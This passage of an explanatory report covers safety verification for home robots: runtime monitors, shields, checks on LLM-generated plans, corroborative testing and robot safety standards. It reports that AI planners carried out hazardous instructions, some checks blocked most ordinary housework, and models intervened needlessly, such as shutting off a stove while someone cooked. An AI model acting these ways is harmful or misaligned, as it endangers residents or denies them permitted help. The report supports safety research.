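More demonstrations would not correct this if the whole family does the same. The labels in π0.7's training data, as Ai and colleagues describe them, would not correct it either. Human annotators mark mistakes such as a failed grasp or the wrong step, and rate how well the robot did the task. They would probably give full marks to a quick, smooth delivery over somebody's lap. They would need a separate label for risk, and instructions on what counts as risky.

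Policies that learn from very few examples are especially vulnerable to bad demonstrations. Sunday gave four copies of its model one demonstration each of a different folding technique, and all four then used their new technique on an unfamiliar garment. A single bad demonstration might also be enough to teach a bad technique. *JEDI* (2026) describes a policy that uses a bank of stored demonstrations while it works, with no further training, and warns that it will also follow wrong or harmful ones. The paper recommends controlling who can add to the bank and keeping separate safety limits.

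### Adding a written rule

Developers can teach a policy what imitation leaves out by training it under a written constraint. Fan and colleagues had π0.5 perform simulated tabletop tasks 1,600 times and used their formulas to sort the successful runs into safe and unsafe ones. They formed 607 pairs of safe and unsafe runs with the same starting position and trained the policy to favour the safe run in each pair. In 200 new test runs, the share without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions of the training, while success fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. The gain is worth the small drop in success, but about one run in eleven still broke a requirement.

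Someone has to write the constraint, and *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) notes that the right one depends on the setting. Spilled liquid is a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

A program can sometimes infer the rule from the demonstrations instead. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) uses a method based on what the demonstrators avoided. The program simulates movements that would have taken less effort than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator was doing the task as efficiently as the rules allowed, each of these easier movements must have broken a rule. The program then looks for a forbidden region that every easier movement enters and no demonstration does.

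For example, if the daughter always carries tea around the rug when crossing it would be shorter, the program could infer this rule:

G ¬(*carrying tea* ∧ *on rug*)

A person can read the inferred rule and correct it. The rule would be wrong if, for example, the demonstrator walks around the rug only to switch on a lamp. The assumption that demonstrators act efficiently also fails when they are careless. If she regularly carries hot tea across the rug, the program will infer that crossing it is allowed.

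Once someone has approved the rule against carrying tea across the rug, a model checker can test whether the decision layer ever orders the robot to break it. If a learned policy controls the robot's movement, the engineer still needs trials, or a check while the robot runs, to find out whether the robot stays off the rug.

### Learning after delivery

A trial tests one particular set of model weights. Sunday used the same version of its model for all 785 attempts in its test, but it plans to keep correcting failures and to send each improvement to all its robots. After an update, the test results apply to a model that the robots no longer run.

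Adding a behaviour with TeachMe at least leaves the text of the old ones unchanged. Further training, however, changes weights that many skills share, so teaching the robot to handle towels could unintentionally alter how it carries tea. The developer therefore has to test tea-carrying again.

Repeating the tests after each update is feasible for common failures. Memo takes a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds to fold a garment, so 300 folds take one robot about 11 hours. Testing 50 skills of that length would take about 23 robot-days, which a company with a few dozen robots could manage. But showing that a robot hurts someone less than once in 18,000 tasks would take about 55,000 trials without an injury for every update, in enough different homes for the trials to count as independent.

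*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from deployment as one way to improve a policy. The robot tries tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the score reflects only whether the task was finished, training treats unsafe successes as good examples. At the rates Fan and colleagues found in simulated kitchens, more than a third of those examples would violate a safety requirement.

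Some designs store part of what the robot learns in a form people can inspect. A bank of demonstrations like the one in *JEDI* leaves the weights fixed, and an engineer can delete a bad demonstration. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer by telling it each step. They can then use the recorded instructions to train a separate network to issue the steps itself, in phrases such as "open the fridge door". An engineer can read these phrases and compare them with written rules before the robot acts, much as with commands from the Care-O-bot's decision layer. But "open the fridge door" does not specify how hard the arm will pull, or whether the robot will wait for someone standing beside the door to move.

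## Checking the robot's plans and actions while it runs

A neural network with billions of weights may be too large to verify, but its output can be a command as short as "drive to the living room". An engineer can leave the network unverified and put a small, verified program between it and the motors. If that program has correct information and blocks every command that would break a rule, the robot will follow the rule whatever the network outputs.

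### From a household rule to a verdict

Suppose a household has the rule that the robot must never leave the kitchen while the stove is on and nobody is there. Leaving involves two successive moments, one with the robot in the kitchen and one with it outside, so the formula needs the operator "next":

G ¬(*robot in* ∧ X (¬*robot in* ∧ *stove on* ∧ *nobody in*))

A run-time monitor receives sensor readings one at a time, as they arrive. A translator therefore turns the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton stores only the facts about past readings that it needs to check the formula. In this example, those are whether the robot was in the kitchen at the last reading and whether it has already broken the rule.

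| State | New reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| In | Robot in the kitchen | In |
| In | Robot outside, and the stove is off or somebody is in the kitchen | Out |
| In | Robot outside, stove on, nobody in the kitchen | Breach |
| Out | Robot in the kitchen | In |
| Out | Robot outside | Out |
| Breach | Anything | Breach |

One evening might go like this:

| Time | Event | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
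| 18:00 | The resident turns on the stove, with the robot beside her | In | No breach so far |
| 18:04 | She goes to the bathroom | In | No breach so far |
| 18:05 | The robot drives to the living room | Breach | Rule broken |

At best, a monitor can report that the robot has not broken this rule so far, because the robot could still break it later. A monitor can never report a breach of a liveness property, such as "the stove is eventually turned off", because only an endless run can break it. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to score simulated home robots and avoids this problem because every test ends. Its monitor checks some conditions at every step and others only in the final state. A real household has no final state, so the stove rule needs a deadline. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an oven that must be off within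 ten minutes of being turned on.

The stove rule also has a gap. If the robot had left at 18:03, while the resident was still cooking, the automaton would have moved to Out and stayed there when she left a minute later. Nobody would be watching the stove, but the monitor would report nothing. A stricter rule would cover this case:

G (*stove on* → (*robot in* ∨ ¬*nobody in*))

A monitor can check the stricter rule just as easily, but the robot can't always obey it, because the resident can break it by walking out.

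### Monitors, shields and motion filters

The robot is already in the living room by the time the monitor reports the breach at 18:05. A shield checks each command before the robot carries it out. When the planner proposes driving to the living room, the shield detects that this would lead to Breach and substitutes a permitted command, such as turning off the stove or waiting.

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, a rule might trigger when the robot is about to pour something, check whether the target must stay dry, and stop the robot if so. Other enforcements ask the user or substitute a different action. Evaluating a check took about a thousandth of a second for a household robot.

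A motion filter works on continuous movement instead of whole commands. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, describe one that represents the robot's hand and an obstacle as ellipsoids and corrects the movement only when a collision is imminent. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe. Here *h* could be the distance to a person minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter permits only movements that satisfy:

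dh/dt ≥ −αh

If α is 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second when *h* is 50 cm, but only 20 cm per second when *h* is 10 cm. The permitted speed shrinks with the margin, so *h* never becomes negative.

| Component | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It reports every breach of a safety property, but prevents none | Correct sensor readings |
| Shield | The robot never carries out a command that breaks the rule | Correct readings, commands that have the expected effects, and at least one permitted command at all times |
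| Motion filter | Distance or speed stays within its limit | Accurate positions, motors that respond as expected, and enough time to react |

Correct sensor readings are hard to get in a home. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that rule-based checks struggle in cluttered rooms, partly because the scene descriptions they receive are unreliable. For example, if a sensor mistakes a dog for a person, the shield will let the robot leave the stove unattended.

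If rules conflict, as ALMI's smoke and fall rules did, there may be no permitted command. Suppose the robot must also reach a fallen resident within two minutes, and she falls in the bathroom at 18:05. If the robot can't turn off the stove, the shield can't keep it from breaking one of the two rules. Engineers therefore need to look for such conflicts before they install the shield.

Delay can use up a motion filter's whole margin. If its position readings are half a second old, a hand approaching at 20 cm per second is already 10 cm closer than they show. The filter also can't prevent injury when someone walks into a stationary arm. Language models are far too slow to filter motion. In ElMallah and colleagues' tests, the median response time to a hazard alarm ranged from 5 to 89 seconds across models. That is fast enough to deal with a pan that catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm, but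 too slow to stop a cup from tipping over.

### Helping someone into a jacket

When a robot helps someone put on a jacket, a sleeve may catch on an elbow. The robot can't block this as it would block a command, and pulling a little harder may be harmless or may hurt the person. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025), the robot therefore estimates the risk as it works.

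Their model is a Markov chain with ten states, including normal dressing, a possible snag, a snag that gets worse undetected, a request for the person's help, the robot's own attempt to free the sleeve, and an abandoned attempt. A hazard analysis supplied five requirements:

- The robot abandons the task in less than 10% of cases.
- It completes the task in more than 90%.
- The expected cost of undetected snags stays below a set limit.
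- The chance of freeing a snag is as high as possible.
- The robot finishes within the planned time in at least 95% of cases.

Running a model checker while the robot helps someone dress could take too long, so Rafiq and colleagues used PRISM and a related tool beforehand to derive algebraic formulas for the key probabilities, in which letters stand for the numbers that vary. While the robot works, it only has to substitute its latest estimates for the letters.

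Those estimates combine an initial value with evidence from the force sensors and the person's spoken comments, and recent observations count for more. Suppose the initial chance of a snag is 10% and carries the weight of ten observations. If the robot then makes ten equally weighted observations and five are snags, the new estimate is halfway between 10% and 50%, or 30%. If a calculated risk passes its limit, the robot slows down and uses less force, or stops. It can also ask for help, change its path or abandon the task. If the person reports pain, the robot slows down first and abandons the task if necessary.

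The results come from calculations with the model. The chance of freeing a snag stayed above 60% if either the person's help or the robot's own recovery was reliable, so each could compensate for the other. The risk of an undetected snag fell steeply as detection improved, which suggests spending money on better force sensing first. Rafiq and colleagues had tested the slowing, recovery and stopping responses in physical trials with simulated snags, but this study does not compare dressing with and without the probabilistic model.

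Two of the formulas need correcting before anyone relies on them. The completion requirement is that the robot *eventually* finishes with probability above 0.9. In the printed model, a robot that gives up goes home and later starts again, so it eventually finishes with probability 1, however many attempts it abandons. The formula should cover a single attempt. The printed expression for the probability of an undetected snag also fails for some inputs, giving about −1.6 when the robot has a 0.9 chance of detecting a possible snag and a 0.5 chance of continuing to watch it without acting. These inputs are probably incompatible with another value that was held fixed. A robot should at least reject any result outside the range from 0 to 1.

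The model covers only snagging, and it leaves out the continuous movement of the arm.

### Checking a language model's plan

Many experimental home robots use a language model for planning. The model turns an instruction into a list of steps, which a program can check before the robot moves.

Such planners need checking. SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 simulated household tasks, includes 450 hazardous ones, such as putting bread directly on a stove and turning it on. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight planners refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. On IS-Bench, which tests hazards that arise during ordinary chores, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely, according to ElMallah and colleagues. These are older models, but in newer tests by Chang and colleagues, planners mentioned neither the hazard nor the potential victim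 in about half of the harmful runs.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, describe a verifier that checks a plan in a fixed order. Suppose the plan is to turn on the stove, fetch a plate from the dining room and serve the soup:

1. Are all the actions and objects known?
2. Can the robot carry out each step when it comes to it? It couldn't pick up the plate with a full hand, for example.
3. Does the resulting sequence of states satisfy the safety rules? If nobody else is in the kitchen, this plan fails here, because the robot leaves the stove on.
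4. Does the plan reach its goal?

The check stops at the first failure, which the planner can use to write a new plan. Each new attempt takes time and computing power, so Xu and colleagues also used the verifier's results to train small planners. After training, these planners succeeded 70.5% to 76.0% of the time on four sets of planning problems.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes an early system of this kind and applies it to 20 household tasks, with rules such as closing the fridge after opening it. RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a language model to turn general safety principles into temporal logic formulas for the robot's current surroundings, then checks the plan against them. ElMallah and colleagues report that RoboGuard cut unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% when instructions were designed to cause harm.

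Giving the planner the rules also makes its plans safer. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, 82.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's plans were safe when it had no rules, 90.6% when it had them in English and 91.2% when it had them in temporal logic. The checker's main advantage was in repairing plans. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its work up to three times. Counterexamples from the checker raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, while comments from a second copy of the model acting as judge raised it by 5.2. The judge failed to identify the fault in nearly 83% of unsafe runs.

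*RoboSafe* (2025) compares several run-time checks on SafeAgentBench tasks. In its own system, a vision-language model writes a short logical test for each action, such as that there is no fork in the microwave, and the system runs the test as code. ThinkSafe asks a model directly whether each action is harmful. The figures below are averages over three planners.

| Check | Hazardous instructions carried out | Safe tasks completed |
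|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe can also insert a missing step, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. This raised the share of safe plans on longer tasks from 10% to 37%, so most were still unsafe.

AgentSpec did much better in its developers' own test, where hazardous outcomes fell to zero in all ten categories. Without it, they occurred in 79% of the tasks involving breakage and 29% of those involving fire. The developers had written their rules from descriptions of the benchmark's risks, which probably explains much of the difference. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) notes that such rules cover only conditions listed in advance.

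A safe plan can still lead to unsafe movements. In one of Zhan and colleagues' simulators, GPT-5.5's plans were both safe and successful 86.9% of the time. In another simulator, which modelled movement, only 51.7% of its runs were both safe and successful. The tasks differed, so not all of the drop is due to execution.

### Rules that change in translation

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that a plan built from a formula is correct only relative to the translated rule, the objects it refers to and the modelled actions. Taheri and colleagues found a striking mistake in a test of RoboGuard. The hazard was an oven left on with its door open, and the language model produced this formula:

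G ¬*switch off oven*

One faulty formula forbade the robot from turning the oven off. The checker correctly accepted a plan that left the oven on, because the plan satisfied that formula. In experiments with RoboGuard, every harmful plan that the system let through resulted from a faulty formula.

Zhan and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen by comparing models' formulas with ones written by experts. The formulas were logically equivalent 71.4% of the time for GPT-5.5, 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1. None of the three models made grammatical errors, so a program that only checked the notation would have accepted the wrong formulas. Conditional prohibitions, such as "if the stove is on, keep paper away from it", were much harder for the models than unconditional ones. The stove rule at the start of this section is also conditional.

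Experts make mistakes too. Zhan and colleagues illustrate a rule for knives with two formulas:

G (*knife held* → X *cut*) ∧ G (*cut* → X *knife down*)

The robot is meant to pick up a knife, cut and put the knife down. But the first formula requires a cut in the next state, which leaves no time to carry the knife to the chopping board. If the robot is holding the knife while it cuts, the formulas also require it to cut again and put the knife down at the same moment.

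A translation can also be too broad. AgentSpec reports that a language model, asked for a rule against unsafe pouring, wrote one that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes translators that break a requirement into smaller questions and ask for help when an answer is not reliable enough. A simpler precaution would be to test every formula on a few short scenarios that the household has already judged acceptable or unacceptable. For example, the robot might turn the oven on and later off in one scenario, and leave it on and go out in another. The faulty oven formula would reject the first and accept the second, so even people who can't read temporal logic could see the error.

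### Needless interventions

ThinkSafe compares badly in RoboSafe's table because it blocks most hazards but also prevents most of the housework. RoboSafe itself loses only about 7 percentage points on safe tasks, but that loss would matter more in a home, where hazardous instructions are far rarer than in the benchmark. If one instruction in 1,000 were hazardous, RoboSafe would prevent about 0.8 hazardous actions per 1,000 instructions and cause about 72 ordinary tasks to fail. Those failures are worth accepting to prevent a fire but not a chipped mug, so a household might reasonably use strict checks only for the stove, knives and hot liquids.

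A check that can only accept or reject a whole instruction must refuse the harmless steps in order to block a harmful one. Taheri and colleagues tested 97 long instructions, most of which combined harmless steps with a harmful one. The right response was to do the harmless steps and refuse the rest, or to refuse the whole instruction if all of it was harmful. RoboGuard responded correctly in 16.5% of cases and let the harm through in 9.3%. RuleGraph, the system Taheri and colleagues built, judges each step separately. It responded correctly in 83.5% of cases and let none of the harm through, although with only 97 trials, the true rate of harm getting through could still be up to 3%. RuleGraph also relies on a language model to apply rules written in English, so it doesn't prove that an accepted plan obeys them.

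ElMallah and colleagues' tests in simulated homes show how hard it is for a robot to know when to intervene. The same smoke alarm may mean an overheating pan, a fire, a resident frying food or a faulty sensor. The robot must turn off the stove and call the emergency services if there is a fire, but do neither if the resident is cooking. Six models acted as the robot's planner in 240 runs and failed 122 of them. In 42 of the failures they did something forbidden, and in 16 they omitted a required intervention. Astra, which had the best overall score, turned off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before looking at any image, both when there was a fire and when the resident was cooking. Gemma, a smaller model, made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made.

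The scoring is debatable. Many people would accept the robot turning off the stove while they cook an omelette if it also responded quickly to fires, especially since they can turn the stove back on. It is harder to justify calling the fire brigade when someone is only cooking.

A fixed rule would not solve the problem. ElMallah and colleagues mention an earlier smart-home system whose example policy closes the water valve whenever the leak sensor is wet. In one of their tasks, a spilled watering can wets the sensor, and closing the valve is a mistake. A shield that enforced the policy would make this mistake every time a spill wet the sensor. A better shield would require a camera image first, if there was time to get one.

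### When stopping is dangerous

A shield's fallback is often to stop the robot. This is usually fine when the robot is carrying socks, but not when it is helping someone out of a chair. The person may fall if the robot lets go when a fault occurs, or be left half standing if it freezes, and their legs may then give way. Asking the person what to do, as some AgentSpec rules would, may take longer than they can hold themselves up.

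For this task, the fallback should be to lower her back into the chair:

G ((*supporting* ∧ *fault*) → (*supporting* U *seated*))

In words, if a fault occurs while the robot is supporting her, the robot keeps supporting her until she is seated. "Until" also requires that she does reach the seat, which a robot with a dead battery can't ensure. Before it starts to lift her, the robot should therefore check that it has enough charge to lower her again and that nobody has moved the chair. The rule also needs an exception for when the robot's grip is injuring her. Fisher and colleagues' account of reliability similarly includes the rare situations in which a good decision means overriding a rule.

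The dressing robot needs the same care when it abandons the task. In Rafiq and colleagues' model, the robot goes straight from abandoning the task to moving home. The model doesn't record whether the gripper has released the jacket. If the sleeve is still caught and the gripper is still closed, moving home would pull on the person's arm. The robot should first stop pulling, then open the gripper, and move away only when its force sensors show that the jacket is free.

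## Combining proofs with tests, and what safety standards require

The dressing robot's model does not record whether the gripper has let go of the jacket. Checking the model again would not reveal the omission, so someone has to compare the model with the robot. The most useful comparisons use methods that tend to go wrong in different ways. A model checker covers every run, but its model usually leaves out weight and friction. A simulator includes them but covers only the runs that someone tries. An experiment uses the real robot, but volunteers seldom have time for more than about a hundred trials.

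### Handing over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, researchers from Liverpool and Bristol applied all three methods to the same task and treated each disagreement between the results as a sign of a mistake. In this manufacturing task, BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, helps a person assemble a table by passing them parts such as a leg. The robot picks up the part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person takes hold and pulls gently. The robot lets go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is taking its weight.

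The researchers wrote eight requirements, most of them based on safety standards for industrial and personal care robots. The main one was a success rate, with a threshold of 95% for use in a factory and 60% for a research prototype.

The PRISM model described the person, the robot, its sensors and a clock in about 300 lines. The simulator ran the robot's real control program with a simulated body and a simplified human head and hand. In the experiments, ten adults each took the object from the real robot ten times.

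### Where the three methods disagreed

The PRISM model initially predicted a success rate of almost 100%, but only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. In the simulations, the object sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand, which the model did not allow for. However, the simulator overestimated how often the robot would drop the object. When the real robot picked up and carried the object 100 times, it dropped it 3 times, compared with 20 in the simulator, which used default values for properties such as weight and material.

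The volunteers completed 88 of their 100 handovers. Recordings of the other 12 showed that the robot dropped the object twice, failed to register a gentle pull seven times, and failed three times because the motion tracker briefly lost the object. The simulator had not reproduced either sensor problem. The researchers gave it more realistic physical values and made its tracker lose the object occasionally. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, by trial and error, until the failures were about as common as in the experiments. The success rate in 500 new simulations was 87.8%.

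Correcting the PRISM model took several steps:

| Version of the model | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Each sensor reading is right 95% of the time | Almost 100% |
| Measured error rates replace the 95% | Almost 100% |
| Each sensor gives one result per handover | 90.0% |
| The grip fails in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| The motion planner fails in 0.2% | 88.0% |

The biggest change came from counting sensor errors once per handover. In the earlier versions, the robot kept taking new readings for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading hardly mattered. But someone who pulls too gently will probably keep doing so, and new readings would then probably repeat the error.

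The researchers built the grip and sensor failure rates from the experiments into the other two models, so both were bound to give a figure near 88%, which makes the final agreement less impressive. They summarise the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but this margin reflects only how closely the methods match one another. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 80% to 94%. This interval is itself approximate, because one volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures. The trials are still good evidence that the robot meets the 60% requirement and misses the 95% one. Predicting the success rate for a new object or a new group of people before running the trials would be a harder test of the models.

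The work was most valuable for finding faults. In one of the 500 simulations, the robot's program crashed because the motion-planning software did not respond in time and the program had no instructions for that case. If this happens once in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that it would not occur in 100 trials. The researchers acknowledge that the crash might never happen on the real robot, but they added it to the PRISM model as a precaution.

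### Faults in a requirement, in the robot and in all three tests

The researchers did not try to reconcile the results for the other requirements, and several of the differences are instructive.

| Requirement | Experiments | Simulations | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, the robot does not hand over the object | Never arose | Met in 53 of 53 | Probability 1 |
| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the object | Met in 88 of 98 | Met in 446 of 446 | Probability 0.88 |
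| The robot starts at restricted speed | Met in 78 of 98 | Met in 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Within 10 cm of the person, the robot's hand moves slower than 250 mm per second | Met in 90 of 90 | Never arose | Not modelled |

In the simulations, the robot always handed over the object when the person was ready, but in the experiments it sometimes did not. The researchers traced this difference to how they had written the requirement for the simulator. The simulator's monitor counted the person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

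The robot's starting speed was sometimes too high when it reset, in both the experiments and the simulations. This was a fault in the robot, and the researchers recommend a speed limit to prevent collisions. PRISM could not have found the fault because the model contained no speeds.

None of the three methods really tested the requirement about an unready person, although their results apparently support it or at least do not contradict it. The volunteers were ready every time, and so was the simulated person. The PRISM model assumed that the person always behaved correctly and that the sensors never wrongly reported readiness. The 53 cases in the simulations match the 32 missed pulls and 21 tracking errors exactly, so in these cases the sensors wrongly reported that a ready person was not ready. None of the methods showed what BERT 2 does when a person touches the object, glances at it and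 turns away.

If three methods still disagree, giving success rates of 92%, 93% and 98%, the researchers suggest that an engineer could at least claim 92%. This is a sensible precaution against a mistake in one method, but it doesn't help if all three leave out the same kind of person.

### From a workshop to a kitchen

The procedure would also work well for home robots, which have to hand things over too. The quicker methods came first. PRISM took less than a minute per property once it had built the model, while 500 simulations at 69 seconds each would take one computer nearly ten hours. Engineers could then save the volunteers' time for questions that only people can settle.

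The 88% figure would not apply to older people using the robot at home. Eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics, none had a disability that would affect the task, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row. An old person with weak hands might pull too gently much more often. The experiment also used a laboratory motion-tracking system, which few homes have.

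The success rate also combines harmless failures with dangerous ones. At 20 handovers a day, a robot like BERT 2 would fail to let go about twice a day and drop something every two or three days. Failing to let go of a mug of tea is a nuisance, but dropping it could scald someone. A home trial should report the rates of these two failures separately.

### What ISO 13482 covers

A company that sells a home robot may also have to satisfy an outside assessor. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with the regulations. They describe it as a legal judgement, usually based on standards written by panels of experts.

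ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international standard for home robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Under the standard, manufacturers should make the design safe in itself, add protective measures and give users the information they need. For a robot that carries tea, this could mean a tray with a high rim, a weight sensor that stops the tray from tipping while it is loaded, and a warning in the manual about overfilled cups.

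A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 edition and also cover robots for professional and commercial use. In mid-2026 it was still a final draft awaiting approval.

The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 divides its general safety requirements into 14 groups, including batteries and other stored energy, the robot's shape, moving parts, noise and heat, stability, collisions, and navigation. The group on "autonomous decisions and actions" has its own part on verification and validation but takes up less than two of the document's 124 pages. Another chapter covers safety-related controls, such as those for stopping, speed and force. The draft sets how dependable these controls must be according to how severe an injury could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it.

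Cutting the power usually stops a wheeled robot safely, but a two-legged humanoid may fall on someone. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), Sárosi reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety published between 2021 and 2025 and found that key standards were lagging behind the technology. China's industry ministry published a draft plan in August 2026 for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do. More than 100 related standards were already in development or early research in China and elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

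### European rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. According to an official note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive.

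The Regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a manufacturer might argue that a robot with Wi-Fi is such an appliance. However, the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex relating its clauses to the Regulation's requirements, so its drafters evidently expect the Regulation to apply to at least some service robots.

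Manufacturers can assess compliance themselves for most machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of higher-risk product that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The final category covers machines with such systems built in.

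Under this wording, a small network that detects people and stops a home robot's arm could need an outside assessment, because it performs a safety function. A network with billions of weights that folds clothes would not need one, because it has no safety function, even though its movements could injure someone. The general safety requirements still apply to the whole robot.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is also uncertain, and the term is not among the 38 that the Regulation defines in Article 3. It could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also networks that developers train and then leave unchanged. Cristal Standards (2025), a firm that works on standards, favours the broader reading, but this is one company's opinion.

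Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures. Suppose someone teaches a robot to lower its tray whenever the television turns off. On a plain reading, the new behaviour is not a substantial modification, however dangerous it is, because the manufacturer provided the teaching program and planned for people to use it. The same is probably true of updates that a company like Sunday plans to send to its robots. The manufacturer would therefore need to show in advance that the robot stays safe whatever people teach it, for instance by adding a shield that no taught behaviour can override.

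Authorities can request the source code or programming logic in a robot's technical documentation when they need it to check compliance. They could generate a model from the Care-O-bot's rules and run the checks themselves. The Regulation defines source code as understandable to humans, which a neural network's weights are not. CEMA, an association of agricultural machinery makers, notes that manufacturers must also store data each time safety software makes a decision. Engineers could replay those records in a formal model to check whether it makes the same decisions as the robot.

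The high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, were also due to apply directly to machinery. Under a 2026 EU amendment, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under that regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

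Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of the cause. EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), points out that the Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full during the transition, but agrees that the effect of the change depends on what the Commission writes.

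### China's proposed ethics standard

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry invited comments by 9 December on a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Under the plan, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask before intimate physical contact and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode (周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). It would also need an identification code that nobody can alter. The ministry plans eight other mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and data recording (Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). Two days earlier, the science ministry had issued ethical guidelines for robot research, which call for people to be able to suspend or stop a robot (Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research,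 development* (2026)).

Some of these requirements would be easy to check formally. The rule on contact, for example, could become:

G (*intimate contact* → *user has agreed*)

The proposal would also forbid robots from encouraging emotional dependence. A formula about the robots' actions alone could not express this rule, because compliance depends on how people respond over months.

### Certifying a robot layer by layer

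Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into specifications that a program could check. Most standards also had little to say about autonomy or uncertainty. To make certification more manageable, they divide an autonomous system into three layers and consider how to certify each. The lowest layer handles immediate reactions, the middle one follows rules and the top one applies broader principles. For a home robot, the division could look like this:

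| Layer | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Steering around a chair | Physical trials, simulation and proofs about motion filters |
| Rules | Calling for help within four minutes of a fall | Model checking |
| Principles | Putting danger to life above privacy | Agreement among the people affected, then a check that the robot keeps to the order |

When a robot learns after delivery, the checks it needs depend on which layer changed. Teaching it a behaviour with TeachMe changes its rules, which then have to be model-checked again. Retraining a network that controls movement changes the robot's reactions, so these need new trials.

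Fisher and colleagues also separate a system's level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that plans its own route may need no supervision, but its scope is narrow. One that also chooses when to clean has a wider scope. An assessor could use this distinction to approve a home robot for fetching objects and giving reminders without approving it for cooking, and widen the approval as evidence accumulates.

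### Where a proof fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its author starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Suppose the claim is that a robot does not drop a hot mug while handing it to someone:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The decision layer orders the hand to open only if it believes the person is holding the mug | Model checking |
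| That belief is correct | Trials that include distracted people and people with weak hands |
| The gripper holds the mug until it receives the order | Repeated carrying tests with full, wet and heavy mugs |
| The rules that engineers checked are the ones on the robot | A record of versions and a comparison of the model with the robot |

The proof supports only the first of these claims, but the engineers can then concentrate their trials on the others.

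*A Corroborative Approach* cites earlier work that recommends keeping the safety argument separate from a "confidence argument", which gives the reasons for trusting the evidence. For a model check, the confidence argument should describe the assumed resident and show that the property is not vacuously true. Without it, an assessor might accept a proof that the Care-O-bot never lowers a loaded tray without knowing that the tray in Gainer's model is always empty.

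Many hazards in ISO's draft would remain even if the robot made every decision correctly. A damaged battery can catch fire while the robot is switched off. A finger can get caught in the robot's elbow joint during a correctly chosen movement. A top-heavy robot can topple at the edge of a carpet. Engineers deal with these hazards by choosing safer batteries, covering joints, lowering the centre of gravity and testing the result.

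The robot's decisions can make some of these hazards worse, and a proof can help prevent this. If tests show that the robot may tip over when it carries more than 3 kg across a door sill, an engineer can prove that the decision layer never commands such a trip, but the 3 kg limit has to come from the tests.

### Should assessors require a proof?

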